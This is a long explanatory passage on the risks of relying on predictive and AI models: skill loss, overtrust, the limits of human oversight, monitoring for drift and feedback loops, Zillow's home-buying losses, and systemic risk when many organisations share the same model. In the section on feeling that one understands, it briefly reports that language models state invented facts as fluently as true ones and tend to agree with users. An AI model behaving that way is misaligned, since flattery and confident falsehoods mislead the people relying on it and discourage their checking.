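A reviewer who has stopped practising may be unable to catch errors even when she tries. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced software to find polyps during colonoscopies. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

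The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed. Critics pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired doctors find fewer growths. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may have kept their skill but stopped searching as hard, which would call for a different remedy.

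Losing a skill matters less when the tool is reliable. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of calculators, which have made people slower at mental arithmetic but seldom make mistakes. Language models are less reliable, and people use them for broader skills such as writing and judgement. The recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) said they often used generative AI even though its work was often worse than their own. Some sent out AI-written messages without even glancing at them. These self-reports don't measure how common the habit is, but they show that people sometimes use output they know is poor.

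The agency could have each caseworker decide some claims without any score. This would give her practice and show whether her unaided accuracy is falling, though nobody has established how much practice is enough.

### Feeling that one understands

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett (2024) warned in *Nature* that AI tools can give scientists illusions of understanding. Researchers may think they can explain something because a tool predicts it well. They may believe they are considering every possible hypothesis when they are considering only those their tools can test. They may also treat a tool as objective when it reflects the views in its training data. Messeri and Crockett based this warning on earlier research on how people think, and did not test how often these illusions occur.

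Suppose an agency analyst asks a language model why detected fraud rose in the spring. The output, which includes a neat chart, is that fraudsters exploited a new claim form. The analyst can now give her manager an explanation, but she may not have considered whether the agency simply investigated more claims that spring. She could test her understanding by writing down what else should be true if the explanation is right, such as a larger rise in detected fraud at offices that adopted the form earlier, and checking it herself.

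Ibrahim and colleagues explain why such mistakes are hard to notice when they come from language models. A model's answer can be partly right, and models use the same fluent, confident language for invented facts as for true ones. They also tend to agree with users, which discourages users from looking further. In a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, 319 people who used these tools at work reported thinking less critically on tasks where they were more confident in the AI. The survey relied on self-reports and can't show whether either caused the other.

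Expertise only partly protects against overtrust. Data scientists also overtrust explanation charts, and most expert analysts in the Anthropic study accepted the outcome measure their assistant favoured. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians fully trusted a medical model's predictions in cases where its builders knew some were wrong. The model came with a gallery of similar patients to explain its predictions. The builders' collaborators liked the gallery, but other users ignored it. This is an anecdote from the builders, but it illustrates how complacent users are the least likely to use an optional check.

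### Can human oversight make a bad model acceptable?

Many laws let governments use a model as long as a person oversees its decisions. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 such laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

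Green argues that none of these approaches offers reliable protection. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Discretion helps only if people use it well, and they often don't. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges regularly overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. None of the policies precisely defines "meaningful" oversight.

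He also argues that these policies can do harm, because a promise of human oversight reassures the public and makes it easier to adopt a faulty model. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who approved the output. A caseworker with 300 flags to review each day would take the blame for errors she had no time to find.

The main evidence that human oversight can work comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a risk score before deciding whether to investigate a report. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that when a fault temporarily made some scores wrong, staff were less likely to follow those scores, even though they did not know about the fault. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) found a 9% gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated. The gap would have been 20%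 if staff had always followed the algorithm. Green acknowledges the first study but thinks most of the evidence points the other way.

The hotline staff had information from the call itself, an advantage many reviewers lack. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that oversight can work, but that the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to stay attentive, and the right intentions. A caseworker who sees only the model's score and the data it used lacks access to the relevant facts, however conscientious she is.

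Green opposes letting machines make government decisions. He would require an agency to justify in writing its use of a model, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before adopting it. This seems right, since the Allegheny staff's success is weak evidence that caseworkers with different information and less time would do as well. The rule would make the agency test its reviewers as well as its model.

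### Which remedies work

One remedy is to have people record their own estimate before they see the model's. In the third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants priced every apartment before they learned that there was a model. Those who later saw the formula were no worse at correcting its errors than those who didn't. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, because the researchers did not randomly assign people within one experiment to estimate first or not. At the agency, if caseworkers see only flagged claims, they know that the model flagged a claim before they open the file. Mixing in unflagged claims and hiding the score until the caseworker has recorded her view would solve this, and would also give her a chance to catch claims that the model should have flagged.

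Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this remedy along with forced pauses. They asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than ordinary explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People disliked the designs that helped most, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others. There is little evidence that a pause alone helps, and a busy caseworker may spend the 30 seconds working on another file.

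Training has had mixed results. In a 2008 experiment with a simulated control system, Elin Bahner and colleagues exposed some of their 24 participants to failures of an automated aid during training. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Skitka's team found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. The agency should therefore train caseworkers on real mistakes the model has made, and still sample unflagged claims.

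### Planting errors to count the ones people miss

A manager can find out whether reviewers are paying attention by planting errors in the output they review. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

Suppose that software recommends 3,000 suspensions in a month and that caseworkers must confirm each one. The agency adds 200 invented files in which the recommendation is wrong and the evidence against it is in the file. The caseworkers catch 120 of these, or 60%. They also catch 90 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the 90 are 60% of the total, so

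real errors = 90 ÷ 0.6 = 150

They have therefore missed about 60 errors, and about 60 honest people have lost their payments. Because of chance, the true number of missed errors could be between about 35 and 85.

The calculation also depends on planted errors being as hard to spot as real ones. If the planted errors are too obvious and caseworkers catch only 45% of real errors, there are 200 real errors and caseworkers have missed 110. The agency can make the planted errors more realistic by copying past mistakes and changing the names and dates. It can then check the estimate by having a second team carefully re-examine a random sample of the suspensions caseworkers confirmed.

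Planting errors may also improve attention, since people searching pictures find a larger share of targets when targets are more common. If the same is true of people checking the model's output, the catch rate could fall again when the planting stops. The agency should therefore plant a few errors all the time instead of running one large test a year.

A caseworker could catch every planted error by rejecting every recommendation, so the agency must also count the sound recommendations she rejects. It should be careful about ranking individuals, because if ten caseworkers get 20 planted files each, someone who catches 12 could have a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%. A low rate across the whole office is much better evidence of a problem, and the agency should first examine how many files each person has to review in a day. It must also remove the planted files before they reach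 its payment system or the data for the next model.

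## Monitoring a model after it goes into use

Planted errors can show the agency whether its caseworkers are still checking the model's output, but not whether the model is still as accurate as it was in its last test. Its accuracy may fall as claims, forms and fraudsters' methods change. Sometimes the operator causes the fall, as Google probably did when it changed its search engine and made its flu estimates less accurate.

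### What shows before the outcomes arrive

The inputs can change, for example when a factory closes and many young people claim for the first time. If a claim with given facts is still as likely to be fraudulent as before, the model may still work well. The target, in this case fraud, can become more or less common, as when a gang files thousands of extra claims of a familiar kind. The relation between inputs and target can also change. If fraudsters learn that a new bank account attracts attention and start using old ones, an old account is no longer evidence that a claim is honest.

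The agency can see changed inputs the same day, because they are in the claims. It can confirm the other two changes only from outcomes, once investigations close. Until then, the most useful indirect sign is the share of claims that the model flags.

Suppose the agency introduces a form that asks for every address a person has used in the past two years. Some honest people list a relative's address where they only receive post. The software counts it as a house move, and the model raises their scores. The false-positive rate doubles from 2% to 4%, while the model still catches 90% of fraud. Flags rise at once from 2.4% to 4.4% of claims. Precision falls from 18% to 10%, but nobody can measure that until investigations close. If investigations take three months, the agency will by then have opened nearly 50,000 extra ones into honest families. At the costs used earlier, the result of investigating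 every flagged claim changes from a net gain of $10 million a year to a net loss of $69 million a year.

Other changes would leave different traces.

| Change | Claims flagged | Precision | Frauds missed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 18% | 5,000 |
| New form doubles the false-positive rate | 4.4% | 10% | 5,000 |
| Fraud becomes twice as common | 2.9% | 31% | 10,000 |
| New methods of fraud halve the catch rate | 2.2% | 10% | 27,500 |

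A rise in flags doesn't by itself show what caused it. But fraud would have to become more than five times as common to raise the share of cases flagged to 4.4% with the model's error rates unchanged, so a new form introduced the same week is a likelier explanation. The case in the last row is more dangerous, because precision falls just as far as with the new form while the number of flags drops slightly, which a manager could easily mistake for good news.

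### Measuring a change in the inputs

Banks cannot quickly check whether a credit score is still accurate, because a borrower may take a year or more to default. They therefore compare the characteristics of current customers with those of the customers whose data was used to build the model. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes this comparison as an early warning, but cautions that it detects a change in the customers without measuring the effect on the predictions.

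The usual statistic is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides a variable into bands and finds the share of cases in each band when the builder trained the model (e) and the share now (a). Then

PSI = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a/e)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A band whose share stays the same contributes nothing, and any change adds a positive amount. The new form might have this effect on the number of house moves on file:

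| Moves in two years | Old form (e) | New form (a) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 0.06 |
| One | 15% | 25% | 0.05 |
| Two or more | 5% | 15% | 0.11 |
| Total | | | 0.22 |

By a common rule of thumb, a total below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major change. The total here is 0.22, which is high enough that somebody should find out what happened. Half of it comes from the smallest band, and *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one such band can cause a false alarm. If a band empties, the index becomes infinite.

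The index can also miss a serious change. If the agency applies it to the model's output, with one band for flagged claims and one for the rest, the jump from 2.4% to 4.4% gives a PSI of only 0.012, because two claims in a hundred have changed bands. Under the rule of thumb, that is too small to matter, although twice as many honest families are now under suspicion. When an output is rare, the agency should track its share directly.

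*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* proposes replacing the rule of thumb with a significance test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce an index that large. This would help a small office, because with ten bands and only 100 claims in each period, chance alone gives an average index of about 0.18.

Across the whole agency, a significance test has the opposite fault of flagging changes too small to matter. Suppose the share of claimants with a new bank account rises from 10.0% to 10.1% in a year, with 10 million claims in each year. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a trillion, yet the index is about 0.00001 and the model's results would hardly change. With millions of records, almost any real difference is significant, so tests on several hundred facts would raise constant alarms and staff would soon learn to ignore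 them. The agency should set its limits by the size of a change and its effect on claimants.

### When decisions change the data

Some drift comes from acting on the model. Suppose a city has two areas, and patrols find a crime on 10% of visits to the first and 11% of visits to the second. In the first month, the police divide their patrols equally, so the second area supplies 11 of every 21 recorded crimes. If they then divide each month's patrols in proportion to the previous month's recorded crimes, the second area gets 52% of the patrols in the second month, and its share of recorded crime grows again. The ratio of its patrols to the first area's rises by 10% a month, so a one-point difference in crime gives the second area 99% of the patrols after 50 months.

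Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that the same thing happens in a model where records accumulate. If two areas have crime rates of 10% and 11%, all patrols eventually go to the second area. If the rates are equal, the final split depends on the early records and chance, and the records never show that the areas are alike. If the officer instead goes to a random area each day, the records converge on the true rates. In simulations of the two busiest areas of Oakland, California, the busiest should have received 57% of the patrols but ended up with all of them.

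Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because they enter the records regardless of where police patrol. If these reports account for half the data, the paper's formula gives the busiest area about 60% of patrols, which is close to the correct share. But this assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate in every area.

Ensign and colleagues also offer a remedy that changes only the model's inputs, so an operator can use it without understanding the model. If 90% of patrols go to one of two areas, the operator discards 90% of the crimes patrols find there and 10% of those they find in the other. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing system, this made the predicted split roughly correct, though the predictions remained noisy. The remedy may not work if patrols are better at finding crime in some areas than in others. The benefits agency risks a similar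 loop if it trains next year's model only on the claims that this year's model selected.

Acting on a model's accurate predictions can also make the model look inaccurate. Suppose a hospital alert picks out 100 patients a month, 40 of whom would become seriously ill without treatment. If doctors treat all 100 early and prevent 30 of those illnesses, only 10 patients become ill, and the alert's precision seems to fall from 40% to 10%. Switching the alert off because of this apparent drop would bring back the 30 illnesses. Retraining the model on these records would lead it to rate such patients as low risk, which is the mistake the pneumonia models made about patients with asthma.

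*Before Sepsis Strikes* suggests a silent phase before a model's outputs influence care. During that phase, the hospital could measure the alert's accuracy without this distortion. Once doctors act on the alert, the hospital needs to record who received treatment because of it. It can then judge the alert by whether fewer patients fall ill on wards that use it than on comparable wards that don't.

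### Zillow bought homes faster than it learned their prices

Zillow, an American property website, ran a business, Zillow Offers, that bought, renovated and resold homes. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors on an earnings call that the business depended on forecasting what a home would sell for three to six months later (Fortune, 2021). Zillow Group (2021) said on the same call that it had aimed to keep its results on homes within two percentage points of breaking even, but they went from a gain of 5.8% in the second quarter of 2021 to an expected loss of 5 to 7% in the fourth. "Our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible," Barton said (Inman, 2021).

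Zillow's finance chief, Allen Parker, said the forecasts had lagged behind fast-rising prices early in the year, when the company decided to buy more homes. Then price growth slowed sharply. Prices were still rising, but Zillow had paid more for the homes than it now expected to get back.

In the third quarter it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021), so it was making new bets more than three times as fast as it was settling old ones. Buying many homes gave little protection against forecast errors. If single forecasts were typically 10% off in unrelated directions, the average over 9,680 homes would be off by only about 0.1%, but a slowdown across the market pushes the errors in the same direction, so they don't cancel out.

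Zillow Group's *Form 8-K* (2021), a filing with the American securities regulator, records a $304 million write-down on homes that cost more than they were likely to sell for. The home business lost $422 million before tax that quarter, according to the company's results announcement (Zillow Group, 2021). Write-downs for the whole year came to $408 million, according to Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*. The company closed the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce, or 2,000 jobs according to The Real Deal (2022).

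In the filing, the company blames unpredictable prices, but also limited capacity and other operational problems. Barton told investors that the company could have solved its forecasting problems in most markets, but that it would have had to risk too much capital to reach a profitable size. The documents don't support describing the episode purely as a model failure.

A popular theory outside Zillow is that sellers accepted mainly the offers that were too high. Suppose the forecasts were right on average, with half the offers $20,000 too high and half $20,000 too low. If sellers took 15% of the high offers and 5% of the low ones, three quarters of the homes Zillow bought would have been overpriced, and it would have overpaid by an average of $10,000 across all its purchases. Testing the forecasts on every home in the market would not have revealed this. Zillow disclosed that only about 10%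 of serious sellers accepted its offer, so strong selection was possible, but the figure doesn't show that it happened. Selection alone can't easily explain the swing from gain to loss, since sellers were just as free to refuse low offers in the spring.

The business depended on a home's price months later, while the Zestimate, Zillow's public estimate of a home's value, concerns the price today. This counts against another common explanation, that the Zestimate was to blame.

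### How many hospitals monitor their models

Recent evidence on how often operators check models in use comes mainly from American hospitals. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that in 2024, 58.1% of hospitals evaluated and monitored models after introducing them. Among hospitals that used machine learning, the share that had checked the accuracy of all or most of their models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share that had checked them for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%.

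A positive answer in such a survey may not mean that a hospital monitors its models over time. The survey questions described in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* ask what proportion of a hospital's models have had each kind of check, so a single check in the first month could count. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of the research, most of the hospitals that monitored their models did not check continuously for drift. Hospitals often learn within days whether a patient became ill, so monitoring should be easier for them than for a benefits agency.

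### Audit samples, limits and a fallback

The agency's best protection against a fall in the catch rate is to investigate a random sample of the claims its model did not flag. If it samples 2,500 of these claims a quarter, it should find one or two frauds while the model catches 90% of fraud, and about seven if the catch rate has halved. If it raises an alarm whenever it finds five or more, it would have a false alarm in roughly one quarter in a hundred and would detect the halved rate about five times in six.

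The same claims provide examples of missed fraud for training the next model. Ten thousand of them a year represent nearly 9.8 million unflagged claims, so the builder should give each one a weight of about 976. Otherwise the training data will still consist mostly of claims that the old model flagged.

The agency should also keep scoring every claim with its previous rule in the background. If the rule and the model both start finding less fraud, fraudsters have probably changed their methods, or investigators have changed theirs. If only the model gets worse, the problem is more likely in the model or in an input the rule doesn't use. For instance, a rule that didn't use addresses would have kept flagging the usual number of claims after the new form arrived.

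Someone then has to act on the signs. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends setting criteria in advance. When a model breaches them, the institution decides whether to recalibrate, retrain or temporarily withdraw it, and tests it again before further use.

| Sign | When it is known | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
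| Share of claims flagged | Daily | Outside 2% to 3% for a week | No new suspensions while staff look for a changed form or data feed |
| Precision | When investigations close | Fewer than 150 frauds in a random 1,000 flagged claims | Send letters instead of opening investigations |
| Fraud among unflagged claims | When investigations close | Five or more in a quarter's 2,500 | Return to the old rule while the vendor retrains the model |

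An investigation is worth its cost only when precision is at least 16.7%. The second limit is a little below that, so that chance variation seldom triggers it. Letters remain worthwhile at much lower precision. The agency should follow the same 1,000 claims until every investigation closes, because those that close first may be the easy ones.

Limits also have to allow for ordinary variation. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a Covid-19 model whose AUC stayed at about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but varied between 0.66 and 0.74. A limit of 0.68 would have stopped the model during a temporary dip.

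A named manager should have the power to pause the model without asking the vendor. The written limits should also cover decisions already under way, because a pause doesn't undo them. Zillow stopped making new offers in October 2021 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021), but two weeks later it still expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on homes it had already agreed to buy. The losses turned out to be smaller than expected. When the agency pauses its model, it should restart any payment that staff suspended because of the faulty scores and continue it while a caseworker reviews the claim.

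The fallback needs regular use, or it may not work when it is needed. The old rule can't run if staff have let its data feed lapse, and caseworkers who haven't chosen claims without the model in two years will be slow at it. One office could work without the model for a day each quarter and count how many claims it gets through. If the whole agency could investigate only 50,000 claims a year this way, managers should decide beforehand how to choose them, and include some picked at random.

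## When many organisations rely on the same model

If the benefits agency's model fails, the agency can pause it and go back to its old rule, and the failure harms only its own claimants and budget. But vendors usually sell a model to many customers, and a flaw then affects all of them at once. A gang that learns to evade the model at one agency can use the same method at the others. If one agency's software flags a family's honest claim as suspicious, the next agency's software will do the same.

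### Ten firms and one error

Suppose ten firms each have a 1% chance per year of failing because of a model error. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01^10, or 10^-20. If the firms share one model, that chance is 1%.

| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures in a century | 10 | 10 |
| Chance in a year that at least one firm fails | 9.6% | 1% |
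| Chance in a year that at least two fail | 0.4% | 1% |
| Chance in a year that all ten fail | 10^-20 | 1% |

Each firm's own risk is the same in both columns, so a firm that looks only at itself has no reason to object to sharing a model. The difference is that the other nine insurers can take over the customers of one that fails alone, but no insurer can do so if all ten fail together.

Partial sharing is dangerous too. If a tenth of each firm's risk comes from a common source, such as the same faulty historical records, the chance that all ten firms fail together is still about 0.1%. That is a tenth of the chance with a single shared model, but 10^17 times the chance with independent errors. Guidance for banks uses the term "aggregate model risk" for a similar problem inside one bank, where several models share data or assumptions.

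Sharing a model also hides its errors. If nine insurers quote $1,000 to cover a house against flood and a tenth quotes $3,000, somebody will ask why, and may discover that the nine are using an outdated map of the river. If all ten use that map, their quotes agree, and the agreement looks like evidence that they are correct. Similarly, if the benefits agency finds that the vendor's other customers also flag 2.4% of claims, it learns very little about whether the flags are right.

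### What insurers worried about

Insurers that cover hurricanes and earthquakes depend on catastrophe models from a handful of vendors. *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, a 2015 white paper by the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party, examines the danger of shared error and sorts its sources into models, organisations and behaviour. The working party included researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the insurer Amlin, and brokers, vendors and other specialists.

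Models can share a gap in their data or scope. If every insurer fills in missing facts about a building with the average for its area, they will all misjudge the same unusual buildings. The white paper also describes the 2011 floods in Thailand, which hit many industrial estates at once. Catastrophe models left out the losses businesses suffer when a flood stops their suppliers. Lloyd's of London estimated its liability from the floods at £1.4 billion.

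Organisations have reasons to choose the same model. Building one is expensive, so a few vendors dominate, and they concentrate on the risks that most customers ask about. A standard model is also easier to get past a regulator. Surveys by consultants show model builders what their competitors assume about rare disasters, which encourages them to assume the same. Staff gain little by departing from the standard model. An underwriter who thinks it understates flood risk and charges more will lose customers in every dry year, and may have left the firm before a flood proves her right. If she follows the model and the flood comes, she is less likely to be blamed because everyone else made the same mistake.

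The main behavioural danger is what the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party calls the autopilot problem, in which a system takes over a task that people used to do and the people become its overseers. This encourages automation bias and also affects skill across a whole market. Older underwriters can fall back on what they learned before models were in use, but younger ones may never learn to price a risk without a model, and severe catastrophes are too rare for them to learn from experience. Faster reporting makes the problem worse. A chief underwriter who once received a quarterly report with an actuary's comments on its limits can now get the same figures every day without the comments.

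People also check surprising results more carefully than expected ones. If a new estimate is far from the market's, they look for a mistake and often find one. But they accept an equally faulty estimate if it agrees with the market, so the errors that survive are the ones everybody shares.

### A scorecard and its limits

The white paper offers a scorecard that an insurer can use to examine its own contribution to the problem. The scorecard scores each of ten factors from 0 (best) to 5 (worst), multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results and divides by 5 to give a final score from 0 to 100.

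| Factor | Weight | What the insurer estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | 7 | Share of data that is first-hand and reliable |
| Data granularity | 9 | Share of data without the detail the model expects |
| Model diversity | 14 | How evenly results depend on different models or parts |
| Model shopping | 9 | Share of models it chose for scientific merit and fitness, as opposed to price or easy approval |
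| Model market | 11 | Share of models or methods with fewer than three suppliers |
| Autopilot | 10 | Share of key figures that arrive too often for review |
| Uneven error checking | 7 | Chance that someone carefully checks a normal-looking decision |
| Control of modelling | 5 | Share of the process with effective, documented controls |
| Risk diversification | 14 | How evenly it spreads its business over different risks |
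| Market competition | 14 | Share of business in markets where prices can fall over 30% below the technical price |

In the white paper's invented example, a company's score improves from 61.6 to 57.8 in a year. New suppliers entering the market account for 4.4 points of improvement under "model market" alone. Without those points, the score would have got slightly worse, because the company's business had become less varied and its documentation had deteriorated.

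The score's developers had few records of past systemic failures to learn from, so they set its weights using expert opinion, a simulation and a pilot experiment on underwriters. They call the result a rough indicator and advise against using it to make decisions or compare companies. They also think regulating with it would be unwise, because firms would learn to improve the score without reducing the risk. Sandberg (2015), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, says the score matters less than examining one's own processes to find what needs fixing.

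The diversity measure also doesn't detect shared mistakes. A firm that relies equally on three models gets the best score, even if all three were trained on the same records and get the same cases wrong. The firm would have to compare the models' errors to see whether they overlap.

### A simulated insurance industry

Amlin's successor, MS Amlin, also paid for a test of the idea. In *A simulation of the insurance industry*, Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2019) built an artificial market of customers, insurers and reinsurers (firms that insure insurers). It had 20,000 properties in four regions, and a catastrophe struck each region about once every 33 years. Insurers earned premiums, paid claims and went bankrupt if they ran out of money.

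Each insurer used one of up to four risk models to decide how much business its capital could support. Each model underestimated the danger in a different region and overestimated it in the other three, so all four were equally accurate overall. The researchers simulated the market 400 times with all firms using one model, then with the firms divided among two, three and four models, using the same sequence of catastrophes each time. They counted the events in which more than 10% of firms failed.

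| Models in use | Large failures, capital at least twice the model's estimate of a severe loss | Large failures, capital at least equal to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4,212 | 22,486 |
| Two | 3,013 | 16,137 |
| Three | 1,981 | 12,419 |
| Four | 1,561 | 10,323 |

With the larger reserve, going from one model to four cut large failures by 63%. The total number of bankruptcy events, large and small, was similar. The market with four models also supported about 30% more insurers, though Heinrich, Farmer and Sabuco give around 20% in their 2021 summary of the published version. They add that the number of uninsured properties halved.

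The table also shows that the size of the reserve mattered more than the number of models. An industry with one model and the larger reserve had fewer than half as many large failures as one with four models and the smaller reserve. Reserves help no matter which model is wrong, but they tie up money that insurers could use elsewhere.

Heinrich and colleagues describe their market as entirely hypothetical, since they did not fit it to data from real insurers. The simulation also favours diversity, because whenever one model underestimated a region, the other three overestimated it. Real vendors who learn from the same hurricane records may all underestimate the same coast. Because the simulated models were equally good, the results cannot show whether an insurer should accept a worse model for the sake of variety.

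Real insurers, by contrast, were coming to rely on fewer vendors' models. In surveys by Bermuda's financial regulator, which the paper cites, the share of insurers using a single vendor's model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017. The share using all three main vendors fell from 21% to zero.

### How a better ranking can produce worse hires

Sharing a model can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, choosing in random order. Each firm can use its own private ranking of the candidates or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both make worse hires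 on average than if neither had adopted it.

In an invented example, firms choose from two good candidates and one bad one. A firm's own ranking puts the bad candidate first 20% of the time, second 30% and last 50%. The algorithm puts that candidate first 10% of the time, second 40% and last 50%. Nothing distinguishes the two good candidates, and the firms' own rankings are independent of each other. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the bad candidate.

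| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 24% | 25.75% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 17% | 25% |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and face a 25% risk. If both had kept their own rankings, the risk would have been 24%. When they share the algorithm, the firm that chooses second must take the second name on the same list, who is the bad candidate 40% of the time. With its own ranking, it would judge the remaining candidates afresh.

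The loss in this case is only one percentage point, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm would leave both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also sets an upper limit on the total loss in one type of hiring market and concludes that sharing an algorithm does not seem to pose a grave risk there, though it does not settle the question for other types. The result also depends on firms competing for the same people. Benefits agencies don't compete for claims, so their main worry is still the shared error.

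### Language models often make the same mistakes

An organisation that uses language models from different companies, or has one check another, may still get shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured shared errors across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

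Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the shared error. If the key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the true answer and the test will count their agreement as a shared error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a different test, which asked for rough numerical estimates. It found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the key and concluded that they were not the main source of the shared error.

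A different brand name is weak evidence of a different model. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Studies disagree about whether switching to another family of models helps.

- In *Hidden Clones* (2026), which tested 17 models that answer questions about images, errors had a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. By its calculation, the 17 were worth fewer than three independent voters.
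- *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from another family shared no fewer errors with the first model. Checking helped most where the two models' errors differed most, but the study compared only six arrangements.

Asking a second model for a forecast may add little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. If their errors are equally large, averaging the three forecasts reduces the mean squared error by only 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. The paper contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, a range taken from other research. The 0.77 figure doesn't measure shared flaws alone, because any sensible forecasters will err in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

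Taking a majority vote among models helps less when the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Fifteen models that were each right only 80% of the time would reach 99.6% by majority vote if their errors were independent. In the paper's test, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

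Shared judgements can also lead every organisation to reject the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each employer picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings themselves had been random, 0.3% would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% figure overstates how many were wrongly rejected.

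### What financial authorities say

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of the same AI models and data could make firms' trading, lending and pricing move together. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. Both bodies describe how a crisis could happen, and neither claims that one has happened this way. In October 2025 the Board added that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring and lacked data.

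Cundy reports in *Regulators should encourage cat model diversity, says Oxford University study* that Britain's insurance supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, already runs stress tests with a wider range of catastrophe models than the dominant vendors offer. The head of Oasis, an open-source modelling platform, told Cundy that the cost of getting several models approved under European rules had discouraged insurers from using more than one. The European supervisor rejected this and said the quality of models matters as well as their number.

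### The price of variety

An example illustrates the supervisor's point about quality. Suppose all ten firms use the best model, which has a 1% yearly chance of a severe error, and the only independent alternative has a 2% chance. If five firms switch to the alternative, the average number of firm failures per century rises from 10 to 15. The yearly chance that all ten fail together falls from 1% to 0.02%, but the yearly chance that at least five fail together rises from 1% to about 3%.

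Whether splitting the firms between two models is an improvement depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If ten failures do ten times the harm of one, all the firms should use the better model. If ten do a hundred times the harm and five do 25 times, because nobody is left to take over the customers, the split reduces the average harm by about a quarter. In that case, the split is worthwhile until the alternative model is nearly three times as likely to fail as the better one. Using different models therefore makes most sense where failures make one another worse, as in banking and insurance.

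A firm has little reason to use a worse model just to differ from the others, since it alone would get worse predictions while the others shared the benefit. Each firm could instead average several models, which often improves accuracy. But if every firm averages the same three, they will all make the same errors again.

Other remedies don't require anyone to give up accuracy. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party recommends scenarios that don't depend on the model. For example, an insurer can add up everything it covers within one small area and ask whether it could survive a total loss there. The benefits agency could similarly suppose that its model stopped catching fraud and nobody noticed for three months. About 11,250 frauds would get through, at a cost of $22.5 million. The agency can decide whether it could bear that loss without knowing how likely the failure is.

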